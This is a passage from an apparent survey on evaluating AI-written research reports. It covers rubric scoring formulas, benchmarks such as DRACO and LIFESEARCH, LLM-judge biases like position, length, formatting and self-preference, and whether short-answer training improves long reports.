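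These gains may not carry over to whole reports, because checking single sentences is much simpler than judging a report's argument. Even for claims, if a report's 200 claims resembled the sentences in the experiment, the best method would send about 29 of them to people and make about 17 mistakes, compared with 25 for the AI rater alone. About 13 of the 17 would be on claims that no person checked because the AI rater was confident about them.

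## Can a rubric replace the answer key?

A grader who is asked whether a report is good has to weigh everything at once. A rubric divides that judgment into dozens of smaller ones, such as whether the report projects the elderly population for each decade. Teachers used rubrics long before AI researchers did, and *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds from education research. With a holistic rubric, the grader makes one overall judgment, which is fast but tells the student little. With an analytic rubric, the grader scores each criterion separately. Most rubrics in AI benchmarks are analytic.

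### From verdicts to a score

Sharma and colleagues turn the separate verdicts into a score with this formula:

score = sum of (weight × verdict) for all criteria / sum of the positive weights

The verdict is 1 if the report meets the criterion, 0.5 if it partly meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Criteria with negative weights describe faults, so a report "meets" one by committing the fault. Here is a short rubric for the report on Japan's elderly consumers, with verdicts on an imaginary report:

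| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects the elderly population for each decade | +5 | Met | 5 |
| Estimates spending on clothing, food, housing and transport | +5 | Partly met: no transport | 2.5 |
| States its assumptions about pensions and prices | +4 | Met | 4 |
| Treats people in their late sixties separately from people over 85 | +2 | Unmet | 0 |
| Gives spending totals without a source | −4 | Partly met: one total of two | −2 |

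The points add up to 9.5 and the positive weights to 16, so the report scores 59%.

Some benchmarks allow only two verdicts, met or unmet. When Sharma and colleagues try this, they count "partly met" as unmet, which removes partial penalties for faults as well as partial credit for merits. The imaginary report loses its 2.5 points for the spending estimate but no longer incurs the two-point penalty, so its score falls only to 9/16, or 56%.

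Grading with two levels instead of three also produces more agreement between model judges and people. Sharma and colleagues compared the verdicts of three model judges with those of nine people, using macro F1, which averages how accurately the judge identifies each kind of verdict. Scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.76 with two levels and from 0.53 to 0.57 with three. They conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to separate better reports from worse ones. But some of the drop comes from having more options, since random guessing among equally common verdicts would score about 0.50 with two levels and 0.33 with three. Two levels also force a grader to mark a partial answer, such as a spending estimate that lacks transport, as either complete or absent.

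The weights are supposed to show what matters most. Sharma and colleagues treat criteria with weights of 4 or 5 as mandatory and the rest as optional, and they point out that a score of 60% could mean either a dangerous gap or a lack of polish. A second report on Japan that had no population projection but met every other criterion and committed no fault would score 11/16, or 69%. It would beat the first report despite lacking something mandatory. In the 60 rubrics that Aich and colleagues examined, a response that failed only the essential criterion with the least weight could still keep 95% of the score on average.

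*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from the AI search company Perplexity, uses much larger penalties for some faults. A report loses 50 to 500 points for harmful medical advice, while no single merit earns more than 20. The only other difference in the formula is that a total below zero counts as zero. In practice, a 500-point penalty works as a veto because it can cancel everything a report has earned.

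### Where the criteria come from

The formula doesn't help anyone decide what to put in the first column. Benchmark makers have tried four ways of choosing the criteria. Some have people write them for each request. *DeepSynth-Eval* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to extract them from published work, while *DEER* (Han and colleagues) uses a single list that experts drew up for all tasks. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du and colleagues), whose grading method is called RACE, has a model write them from the request alone.

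| Benchmark | Origin of the criteria | Criteria per task | What the judge decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | People, for each request | 26 | Met, partly met or unmet |
| *DRACO* | Specialists with a model's help, for each request | 39 | Met or unmet |
| Zhang and colleagues | Published surveys | 200 | Correct, missing or wrong |
| Han and colleagues | One expert list for all tasks | 101 | Scores out of 10 |
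| Du and colleagues | A model, for each request | 25 | Scores relative to a reference report |

People who write a rubric for a single request can make it very specific. They can also include what an informed reader would expect without being told, such as the side effects of a treatment. This takes many hours, and finding the right people is hard. Sharma and colleagues allowed no drafts from a language model, because reviewers tend to stay close to whatever draft they start from. Their writers had strong technical backgrounds and chose familiar topics, but were not necessarily specialists in them. *DRACO* had 26 specialists, including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts, but each drafted the rubric in conversation with a model, usually in under an hour. A second specialist then reviewed the draft.

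*DRACO* also chose tasks that suit rubrics. It started with real requests to Perplexity's deep research system, used a model to make them more specific, and kept only those for which several experts would agree on what a good answer is. This makes the criteria easier to defend, but it also removes the requests on which clients would differ most, so a good score is weak evidence of how well a system handles those.

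Zhang and colleagues base their criteria on published research surveys. For each survey, a model writes the request that the survey would answer and lists the facts that a good response should contain. Six computer scientists reviewed the results and kept 96 of 322 tasks. The system under test receives the papers that the survey cites, so its score reflects how well it combines sources rather than how well it searches. DeepResearch Bench II does much the same with experts' investigative articles.

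Extraction is a cheap way to get expert content, but the list inherits one author's choices. Wang and colleagues' finding that a typical financial report covers only about half of the questions common to its type suggests how much this can matter. Zhang and colleagues allow for it by giving full marks before a report has covered everything. If a survey discusses ten methods and the threshold is eight, the score for that group of items is

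score = (correct items − wrong items) / 8, up to a maximum of 1

A report that describes eight methods correctly and omits two scores 100%. If it describes those two incorrectly instead, it scores 6/8, or 75%, so omitting a method is safer than guessing.

They handle structure differently because two good surveys can organize the same papers in different ways. Their requests specify the categories and table columns to use, based on the original survey. A judge can then check whether the system put each paper in the right category. But the system no longer has to choose the categories, which is a large part of writing a survey.

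*DEER* uses a single list of criteria for every task, so scores mean much the same across tasks and nobody has to write a new rubric for a new subject. But the criteria are so general that the grader needs to know the subject to apply them. "Does the argument make any leaps?" is a fair question about a report on metal fatigue or one on Japanese shoppers, but answering it takes different knowledge in each case. Han and colleagues therefore give the judge a specialist's notes on each task, and preparing these offsets some of the work saved by using a common list.

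In RACE, a model writes criteria for each request under four fixed headings: comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and presentation. *AgenticFinBench* (2026) adapts this approach to finance. A model drafts each rubric from the question alone, then reviews it in a separate step. A retailer could have such a rubric in minutes, even for a report that nobody else will request. But the rubric may cover only what a model already rates as important.

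### How deep research systems scored

Sharma and colleagues tested three deep research systems in 2025. Gemini's scored 67.7%, OpenAI's 66.4% and Perplexity's 56.6%. With two-level marking, the scores were six to eight points lower, but the ranking was the same.

Sharma and colleagues attribute most of the failures to missed implicit requirements and weak synthesis. In an average task, implicit requirements made up 45% to 49% of the criteria a system failed, but they also made up 39% of all criteria, so systems failed them only somewhat more often than the others. Synthesis, which means drawing conclusions across sources instead of listing them, looks like the bigger weakness. It accounted for 25% to 29% of failures but only 16% of criteria. This comparison exaggerates the gap, though, because the failure figures leave out tasks with no synthesis criteria.

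The systems also did worse on requests that need a long chain of reasoning. They scored three to six points lower on tasks with four or more dependent steps than on tasks with one, a smaller decline than the "sharp drops" Sharma and colleagues describe.

Results from *DRACO* came out in February 2026:

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research, running Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with web search and code tools | 59.8% |
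| Gemini Deep Research | 59.0% |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o3) | 52.1% |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 41.9% |

Perplexity made both the benchmark and the winning system. Two design choices probably worked against the company. The tasks came from requests where users had seemed unhappy with Perplexity's answer, and the team sent back any rubric on which Perplexity's own system scored above 90%. The deep research systems also ranked in the same order under three model judges. But the requests are the kind Perplexity's customers make, and the company has had more opportunity than its rivals to prepare for them.

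About 45% of the tasks went back for revision because the score was above 90%. If the writers make a rubric more demanding, the same system's score can fall from 95% to 70%. Percentages from different rubric-based benchmarks therefore can't be compared, and they don't show what share of the reports a client could use.

The choice of formula affects the scores of very weak reports. *DRACO* also gives a pass rate, which ignores the criteria's weights and counts every avoided fault as a pass. Because 415 of its 3,934 criteria describe faults, a blank page would pass about 11% of all the criteria.

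### Presence and quality

A criterion for whether a report includes something is easier to write than one for whether what it includes is any good. The imaginary report on Japan earned four points for stating its assumptions about pensions and prices, and it would have earned the same four points if those assumptions had been implausible, such as pensions tripling by 2030.

The rubric's author could ask for "reasonable" assumptions instead, but then the grader has to decide what is reasonable, which is the kind of judgment the rubric was supposed to break down. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) warn about such vague wording: a judge instructed only to look for helpfulness and factuality can still give a high score to a well-written response with made-up facts. Alternatively, the rubric's author could specify a range for pension growth. Any grader could check that, but an analyst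 with a good reason to expect faster growth would lose marks. Correcting subjective language tends to introduce rigidity, and vice versa. Aich and colleagues include both in their list of nine ways a rubric can fail.

An experiment at Meta suggests that a general rubric can measure quality badly. According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), the researchers removed a section from published computer science papers and compared it with a replacement written by a model. Model judges preferred the replacement in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. When a judge used a standard grading rubric, it scored the replacement higher every time. The researchers treat the expert's original section as the better one. That won't be true of every published paper, but the replacement is unlikely to be better every time.

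Weights can be wrong even when every criterion is sound. Aich and colleagues had GPT-5.5 play five experts for each task and vote on which criteria were essential, then compared the votes with the weights human experts had given. In 10 of the 48 rubrics they could score this way, the criteria voted less essential tended to carry more weight. Across all 48, the average correlation between votes and weights was only about 0.2. Some of these mismatches may be GPT-5.5's mistakes rather than the rubric writers'.

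### Faults that nobody listed

A rubric penalizes only the faults its author thought of. If a report on Japan confuses the number of elderly people with the number of elderly households, its spending forecast could be badly wrong, but the report would lose no points under the five criteria in the example. A general criterion such as "contains false statements" would cover the error, but the grader would still have to notice it.

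*AgenticFinBench* combines a rubric with claim checking to address this. Every claim that the checker refutes adds a penalty that wasn't in the original rubric, and a critical error also caps the total score. The confusion about households could therefore lower the report's score even though nobody foresaw it. A missing warning still wouldn't lower the score, because there is no claim to refute.

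A rubric can also penalize a single error too heavily. If the population projection is wrong, the spending estimate and the recommendation based on it will be wrong too, and a report may lose marks for all three. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), which deals with grading AI systems that operate a computer, lists this among the systematic failures its developers ran into. They address it by writing criteria that don't depend on each other. *AgenticFinBench* penalizes each error only once.

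### When a model writes the criteria

Sharma and colleagues object that a benchmark like Du and colleagues' is circular, because models write both the criteria and the reference reports. A model also applies the criteria. If none of these models has information about a planned change to Japanese pensions, the change will be missing from the rubric and the reference report, and the judge won't mark down a report that omits it. A system that lacks the same information could then get an excellent score.

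The problem is worse if a model writes and applies the rubric in one step. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* found that the model then tailors the criteria to the work it is grading. Separating the steps prevents this, but a model without information about the pension change will still leave it out of the rubric.

Models also can't be relied on to notice flaws in a rubric. Aich and colleagues planted flaws in human-written rubrics, for example by deleting criteria or making them vague. They showed Claude Opus 4.8 480 of these damaged rubrics, mixed with 60 intact ones, and asked it to name each rubric's flaw, if it had one. It was right 56.7% of the time, and it recognized only 18% of the intact rubrics as sound.

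Asking a model to improve a rubric can also do harm. Sharma and colleagues had a model expand each criterion to about 100 words by adding definitions and examples. With two-level marking, agreement between model judges and people fell by 19 to 22 points. The instructions also told the model to add missing information, so some of the new criteria probably demanded more than the human-written ones. A judge could then apply them correctly and still disagree with the human verdict. Short examples written by people raised agreement by one to three points.

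Models write better rubrics when they have human rubrics to work from. *From Cases to Criteria* (2026) describes a system that searches old rubrics for related requests. It uses whole rubrics to decide what to cover, then individual criteria to decide exactly what to check. Its rubrics were closer to experts' rubrics than those from earlier automatic methods were. The system should work best on subjects that already have good rubrics, and there may be none for a retailer's unusual question.

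### Can criteria fixed in advance capture quality?

D. Royce Sadler, an Australian scholar of educational assessment, made a more basic objection in 2009, writing about university students' work. Any list of criteria covers only a fraction of the things that could matter, and markers often find out which of those things matter for a piece of work only when they read it. They also see work that seems excellent as a whole but gets middling marks on the criteria, and work that does well on the criteria but isn't very good. Sadler thinks adding up separate marks can't reproduce a skilled judgment of the whole.

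A report on Japan might point out that adult children do much of the shopping for parents over 85, so a retailer should advertise to people in their fifties. That could be the most useful idea in any of the reports, but a rubric about elderly consumers may have no criterion that rewards it. If somebody reads the report closely enough to notice the idea, the benchmark maker can add a criterion and have a model judge re-mark every stored report, which takes less work than re-marking a year's essays.

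Northeastern University's *Designing Effective Rubrics*, a guide for teachers, argues that explicit criteria make grading faster and let students work directly towards what the teacher expects. Another common argument for explicit criteria is that graders become more consistent when they all look for the same things.

Research on AI reports supports this for narrow criteria. In Wang and colleagues' study, two model judges agreed far more on specific yes-or-no checkpoints than on general flaws in an argument. But criteria don't guarantee agreement. The physicians who graded single criteria for HealthBench agreed with each other no more, after correction for chance, than Du and colleagues' experts did when they chose between whole reports.

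All of this is compatible with Sadler's argument, because two graders can agree perfectly about an incomplete list of criteria. The criteria that produce the most agreement also leave the most out. A rubric seems a reasonable substitute for an answer key where informed readers would expect the same things, such as population figures and stated assumptions. For the rest, it makes more sense to combine pass-or-fail checks with an expert's broader ratings, as Asthana and colleagues do.

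### Testing a rubric before using it

Recent guidance calls for testing a rubric before relying on its scores. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) recommends running a pilot with human judges and using control submissions. It also recommends that specialists write or at least specify the tasks, and that the results help diagnose where a system fails instead of giving only an average. The paper classifies criteria in four ways, by which part of the work they cover, how a grader verifies them, how verdicts become points, and where the criteria came from.

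*FinProBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, includes a test of this kind. Evaluators apply each new rubric to an expert's work and to at least one model's. The rubric must distinguish the expert's version from deliberately degraded or clearly weaker ones and show where those fall short. The expert's work doesn't have to score highest every time, since a model may have done better. Shah and colleagues tested their clinicians' rubrics in a similar way.

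Somebody could test the five-criterion rubric for the report on Japan by making three bad copies of a sound report: one with the spending forecast ten times too high, one without the warning about pensions, and one with two extra pages of headings and repetition. The first copy would get the same score as the original, because the rubric only checks that the estimates are there. The rubric would probably miss the faults in the other two as well. The rubric's author could then add criteria for all three faults, but this kind of test only shows whether the rubric catches faults that somebody thought to plant.

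## Can a language model grade long reports reliably?

A rubric only helps if the grader applies it correctly, and for long reports the grader is usually a model judge.

### One report, two reports or several

The simplest method is to have the judge score each report on its own. Ten reports then need only ten readings, but nothing keeps the judge's scale consistent. The judge may give 8 out of 10 to every competent report, which leaves many ties, and another judge may give the same reports a 6.

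In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two reports on the same request and chooses the better one. This requires no scale, but n reports make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The nine systems in CompareDR make 36 pairs per request, or 1,440 over its 40 requests. Wu and colleagues found that a new system doesn't have to be compared with every existing one. In a simulation, comparing it with two of six existing systems on each request cut the extra computation by 64% and changed its total score by only 0.3 points on average.

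A judge can also read several reports at once and rank them directly, but the reports may not all fit within the amount of text the judge can process.

### Order, length and formatting

A judge should choose the same report whichever one it reads first, so researchers test for position bias by swapping the order. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 newspaper articles on science. When the judges had to name a winner, swapping the summaries reversed the verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout. The judges mostly favoured whichever summary was next to the article. Letting them answer "equal" and having them consider each criterion separately cut disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. Position therefore seems to matter most when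 a judge sees little difference between the texts but has to choose one.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found that judges from four older families of open-weight models reversed their verdicts 55.4% of the time when the two responses switched places. A judge that guessed at random would reverse itself half the time, so a rate above 50% means the judges were following the position. By contrast, Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found almost no position bias in five judges, but those judges could declare a tie and the two responses were identical. Running each comparison in both orders cancels the bias but takes twice as many judgments, and it can't recover the preference a judge would have had if it had ignored the order.

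Length bias is harder to measure because longer texts often contain more information. In the newspaper experiment, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. After Zarei and colleagues made the models rewrite their summaries until nearly all were about a tenth as long as the article, the longer summary won only 57%.

Soumik separated length from content more directly. In some pairs, one response was about 2.8 times longer but no better. The bias score was the share of verdicts for the longer response minus the share for the shorter one. The score was +0.44 for Llama 3.3, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. In other pairs, Soumik cut one response short, and all five judges chose the complete one at least 88% of the time. Some judges therefore favored padding, but all of them could detect missing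 content when the cut was obvious.

Formatting had a larger effect than length. Four of the five judges strongly preferred a response with headings and lists to plain prose with the same content, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

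### Judges that favour their own answers

A judge that ranks its own answer first may be biased, or its answer may be the best. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, got around this by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight recent models each answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then each ranked all eight answers without knowing who wrote them. For each answer,

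self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

A model's self-preference is how many places higher it ranks its own answers than the other judges do on average. The average self-preference was 1.22 places, and all eight models favoured their own answers, GPT-5.6 Sol by 2.94 places and Qwen 3.8 27B by 0.32. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competition, but its self-preference was 0.97, below the average, because the other judges also tended to rank those answers first.

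Hiding the names of the models that wrote the answers did not reduce self-preference. On a sample of 200 questions, it was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them visible. Removing the rubric also made little difference. The physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't show whether the models' judgments of their own answers or those of the other judges were closer to expert opinion.

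Judges may favor answers from their own model family partly because the wording is familiar. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave these answers 6.7 percentage points more support than other judges did. Text from their own family was also about twice as predictable to the judges, measured per word fragment. Controlling for predictability reduced the family effect by 61%, though this doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference.

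Another likely cause is that a model can't detect its own mistakes. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program could check, such as whether code passes a given test. GPT-5's verdicts on the coding tests were 97% accurate overall, but it was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed if it had written the code itself. The misunderstanding that caused the error may also have kept GPT-5 from detecting it. On HealthBench's medical criteria, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points.

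*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) partly supports this explanation. It compares each judge's apparent self-preference with how that judge treats answers from an equally capable model. This comparison removed almost all of the effect on a set of maths problems, which suggests that the effect came from uncertainty on problems that were hard for the judges. But a strong preference remained for most models on a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The newspaper experiment found no overall self-preference in the one model that served as both writer and judge.

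### LongJudgeBench

Most tests of model judges use short texts. In seven earlier benchmarks that Chen and colleagues list, the average output is between 94 and 446 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Their own benchmark, LongJudgeBench, has 1,966 outputs averaging 9,250 tokens. These include research reports, scientific surveys, creative writing and systematic reviews in medicine, all with expert judgments for comparison. The benchmark also includes a set of long solutions to problems, which tests whether the judge can tell if the final answer is right.

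Chen and colleagues tested seven models as judges, one of them both with and without extended reasoning. The table shows how often two of these judges matched the experts.

| Material | GPT-5.2, no rubric | GPT-5.2, rubric | Qwen3-Max, no rubric | Qwen3-Max, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports from DeepResearch Bench | 47% | 71% | 55% | 71% |
| Reports collected for LongJudgeBench | 36% | 44% | 43% | 50% |
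| Scientific surveys, structure | 42% | 72% | 71% | 80% |
| Scientific surveys, content | 33% | 20% | 72% | 64% |
| Creative writing | 53% | 57% | 59% | 59% |
| Insight in medical reviews | 41% | 39% | 54% | 53% |
| Correctness of long solutions | 71% | 69% | 53% | 54% |

Many of these figures are below 50%, but that doesn't mean the judge did worse than chance. Except in the last row, a verdict counts as right only if it matches the experts' verdict exactly, and a tie is one of the possible verdicts. If the experts tie a share a of the pairs and the judge ties a share b, unrelated verdicts would match with probability

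ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/2

A random baseline of 50% is too high for judges that often tie. Suppose the experts never tie, and a judge that scores reports in whole numbers gives both reports the same score in 40% of pairs. Chance agreement is then 30%, so 47% agreement would be well above chance. Chen and colleagues use the 50% baseline when they describe the average agreement over all their judges and settings, 56%, as only slightly above random.

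Ties also affect how much a rubric seems to help. Adding up scores on many criteria gives finer totals than a single overall score, so fewer reports tie. On DeepResearch Bench, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 24 points with the rubric, but a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties rose only from 0.19 to 0.30. The rubric probably both improved the judge's ordering of the reports and broke many ties.

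Ties can't fully explain the result for survey content. Two experts ranked four surveys on each of 41 topics for accuracy, coverage and depth. Without a rubric, GPT-5.2's rankings barely correlated with theirs (−0.07). With the rubric, the correlation was −0.34, meaning the judge tended to reverse the experts' order. The same model with a rubric did well on structure (0.56), so a developer who tested it only on structure would have missed its failure on content.

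Giving the judge a reference helped most when the reference was in effect an answer key. On the long solutions, the judges' average accuracy rose from 55% to 82% when they could see the correct answer. Elsewhere the gains were uneven. The best combination, Qwen3-Max with a reference, averaged 67% accuracy. Accuracy fell as outputs got longer in only three of the six datasets, so length alone doesn't make a text hard to judge.

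Some of the mistakes are easy to understand. One user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The response was about 12,000 tokens long, mostly general background, with a few sentences on the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26 out of 10, and the experts gave it 5.87. In another case, the judge gave 8.85 to a long explanation of the wrong streaming technology because it confused two similar names, while the experts gave 5.37.

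The judges' choices also still depended on the order of the two texts. On the medical reviews, swapping the texts reversed GPT-5.2's choice in 56% of pairs and Qwen3-32B's, without extended reasoning, in 21%. Chen and colleagues average the results from both orders so that neither position has an advantage, but the judge's verdicts on pairs where the choice reversed remain close to arbitrary.

### Choosing the better report and noticing a change

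CompareDR's evaluator scores each report against some criteria, compares pairs of reports on others, and looks up sources for claims that could affect the result. Wu and colleagues tested it on 80 pairs of reports, and it matched the human verdict on 69 (86%, with a kappa of 0.746). In seven of the 11 misses, the person had called a tie and the evaluator picked a winner.

A plain prompt that asked the same model to compare the full reports matched 67 of the 80 human verdicts, so the test can't show that the evaluator's added complexity helps. All 80 verdicts came from one member of the project team. The evaluator matched that reader's preferences well, but a second reader might have disagreed with some of them. Agreement was lower on individual qualities, at 79% for reasoning and 59% for evidence.

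In the second, harder test, Wu and colleagues made three new versions of each of 40 reports: one better, one worse, and one that was different but equally good. People reviewed the planned edits and confirmed the results. The evaluator then scored each version and its original. A rise of more than 1.7 points counted as an improvement, a fall of more than 1.7 as a deterioration, and anything in between as no change. The evaluator correctly labelled 32 of 40 improvements, 26 of 39 equal versions and only 19 of 40 deteriorations.

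Wu and colleagues summarize this as a macro-F1 of 64.2%. For each of the three labels, precision is the share of the evaluator's uses of that label that are right, and recall is the share of the versions deserving the label that receive it. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and macro-F1 is the average of the three F1 scores. It penalizes an evaluator that relies on one label. Calling every version "equal" would be right 33% of the time but would earn a macro-F1 of only 16%. The 64.2% is probably a little generous, because the team chose the 1.7-point threshold to give the best result on these same revisions.

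Correcting for chance makes the two tests easier to compare. The three kinds of revision were about equally common, so guessing would be right about a third of the time, and the evaluator's 64.7% accuracy corresponds to a kappa of about 0.47. That is well below the 0.746 for the 80 pairs. Part of the gap may come from the use of different judges, since GPT-5.5 judged the pairs and a DeepSeek model judged the revisions.

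But reports from two systems usually differ in many ways at once, and a judge can pick the better one without noticing most of the differences. A revision changes a few passages and leaves thousands of words unchanged. Random variation in a judge's scores can easily hide the loss from one deleted qualification. The judge also has to avoid mistaking mere rewording for improvement.

A developer deciding whether a small update has improved a system faces a task closer to the second test. Side-by-side comparison seems to help here. When the same judge applied the same criteria to each version separately, macro-F1 fell to 37.8%, and the judge recognized only six of the 40 improvements.

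### Do longer reports deserve their higher scores?

*LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 systems on 203 practical research requests. A model judge decided whether each report met about 20 criteria. Systems that wrote longer reports tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.60. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the longest reports, at about 23,700 characters, and scored highest, at 63.4%. In Ansari and colleagues' medical study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.3 places in the ranking of eight.

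As with RubricAtlas, these correlations don't prove that judges reward length for its own sake. A LIFESEARCH criterion may require a particular price, date or source, and a report that contains more of them will usually be longer. Systems that took more research steps also scored higher, with a correlation of 0.76, so more thorough research may have led to both longer reports and higher scores. With only 12 systems, a standard approximation suggests that the true correlation between length and score could be anywhere between about 0.04 and 0.87.

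Several systems don't fit the pattern. Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro wrote about 12,100 characters per report and scored 43.1%, while Hy4 Preview wrote about 10,000 and scored 49.7%. Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote slightly more than Hy4 and came last with 34.7%. Length therefore doesn't guarantee a good score, but a judge could still be biased toward longer reports if it gives some credit for length and more for content.

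Padding tests such as Soumik's and the one in RubricAtlas are better evidence, because they change the length without adding content.

### When is a model judge good enough?

The simplest argument for model judges is cost, because a model can apply hundreds of criteria to a report for less than a dollar. More elaborate judging costs more. For example, CompareDR's evaluation of 360 reports used at least 688 million tokens, including retries, or about 1.9 million per report.

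Some studies also find that judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) had people with graduate training compare ten pairs of AI-written research reports. The judge matched an individual's choice 68% of the time, though with only ten pairs the true rate could be from 54% to 80%. Two participants matched each other less often than that 68%, and the judge agreed with the majority on eight pairs. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.620 for the best judge on one dataset, compared with 0.562 between people. It also found that replacing a judge with a newer model doesn't reliably improve the grades.

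*A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) reports a higher figure, but it is weaker evidence that a model grades reliably. Five people reviewed a judge's scores and reasons on 254 criteria for deep research reports and called 97.5% of them reasonable. They saw the judge's score before giving an opinion, and someone who hasn't chosen a score independently might find both a 6 and an 8 reasonable.

Consistency helps only if the judge is also accurate. When Wang and colleagues chose a judge for LIFESEARCH, they ran each candidate three times on 402 criteria that experts had already marked. Gemini 3.5 Flash without reasoning gave the same verdict all three times on 99% of the criteria, but was right on only 76%. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 84%. Taking a majority vote of its three runs raised accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, because it kept making the same mistakes.

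Using different models as judges has limited benefit. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges from different vendors made correlated errors and agreed with each other more than with human labels, as RubricAtlas's two judges did. In tests by Pombal and colleagues, a majority vote among five model families reduced self-preference but didn't remove it.

A language model judge is most likely to miss errors in a report when it has the same gaps in knowledge as the model that wrote it. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a GPT judge may give high marks to flawed clinical text from a GPT model because neither can recognize the error.

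These weaknesses matter less when the judge is used to rank clearly different systems over many requests, provided its mistakes affect every system about equally. On 30 LIFESEARCH requests, the judge's ranking of seven systems correlated at 0.89 with the human ranking, and both rankings put the top four in the same order. A retailer with reports from seven systems could reasonably use such a judge to discard the worst. But the judge is a poor basis for deciding to sign a lease, because that decision depends on one report and perhaps on one omission.

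A judge also grades more reliably when it can read the sources, so DREAM's argument for judges that can search applies here. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measures this effect with balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 0.5. The strongest judge without the source document scored 0.587, while the weakest judge with it scored 0.775. The retailer would therefore probably gain more by giving the judge the Japanese government's pension announcements than by paying for a better model.

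## Can tasks with checkable answers stand in for reports?

Because reports are hard to grade, many developers test their systems on other tasks. Some rely on transfer, expecting a system that gets better at finding short answers to write better reports too. Others change the task so that a system still has to combine many sources but produces something a verifier can check, such as a table. The two approaches need separate evidence, because a table of competitors might be a good test of research even if practice on short questions did nothing for reports.

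### Does practice on short answers improve reports?

The best-known comparison is in *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026), first posted in November 2025. The paper tests deep research systems on four benchmarks of long answers: HealthBench, Du and colleagues' DeepResearch Bench, and two sets of academic questions, ResearchQA and ScholarQA. The last column below leaves out ScholarQA, where citations count for half of the score.

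| System | Trained mainly on | Average of four | Average without ScholarQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASearcher-Web-7B | Short answers | 10.3 | 4.7 |
| Search-R1-7B | Short answers | 14.9 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3-8B with plain retrieval | No research training | 36.5 | 35.3 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch-30B | Short answers | 50.0 | 51.2 |
| DR Tulu-8B | Long answers | 65.6 | 58.0 |

Two agents trained to search for short answers did far worse than Qwen3-8B, a general model that was given search results with the question. But both agents run on Qwen2.5-7B, which is older and slightly smaller. The comparison doesn't include a score for Qwen2.5-7B before its search training, so we can't tell from it whether that training helped or hurt. Tongyi DeepResearch was also trained mainly on short answers, and it beat plain retrieval by 13.5 points, though it is a larger model.

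Missing citations account for much of Tongyi's deficit against DR Tulu. The existing open agents didn't produce any, so they scored zero on the citation half of ScholarQA. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tongyi scored 89.5 on the content criteria and an earlier version of DR Tulu scored 89.6. Without ScholarQA, DR Tulu's overall lead falls from 15.6 points to 6.8. A client may well need citations, but a developer can teach an agent to add them separately from teaching it research skill. Missing citations don't explain the failure of the two 7B agents, which scored only 9.7 and 13.7 on ScholarQA's content criteria, against 69.2 for plain retrieval.

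Some agents may also score badly because they stop once they have enough for a short answer. WebThinker-32B averaged 28.9 in its normal mode and 50.2 in a mode where the same model follows a fixed procedure for writing reports. Its score on ScholarQA's content criteria rose from 36.7 to 91.2, so the model could evidently produce content that its normal mode left out.

Better short answers can even come with worse reports. When Shao and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a set of search tools in place of plain retrieval, without training it, its average accuracy on three short-answer tests rose from 26.8% to 47.5%. Its average on the long-answer benchmarks fell from 36.5 to 31.9, or from 35.3 to 23.5 excluding ScholarQA. The model was the same, so neither a different base model nor missing citations can explain the drop.

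The team's training experiment also avoids the first confound, because every version started from Qwen3-8B. DR Tulu first learned by imitating about 16,000 worked examples from GPT-5, some ending in long answers and some in short ones. Removing the long-answer examples substantially lowered scores on all the long-answer benchmarks, while removing the short-answer examples noticeably hurt short-answer accuracy but made little difference to long answers. Having less data probably isn't the main reason for the drop in long-answer scores, since those scores had largely levelled off by the time the model had seen half of the full mixture.

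Training on long answers seemed to help with short ones. In the next stage, the model trained by reinforcement learning on long-answer requests only, and its average score on the three short-answer tests rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. Most of the gain came from WebWalkerQA, where the score rose from 31.9% to 39.0%. The SimpleQA score rose by 0.4 points on a sample of 1,000 questions, which chance could easily explain. The model had also seen short-answer examples in the imitation stage, so the result doesn't show that training on long answers alone is enough.

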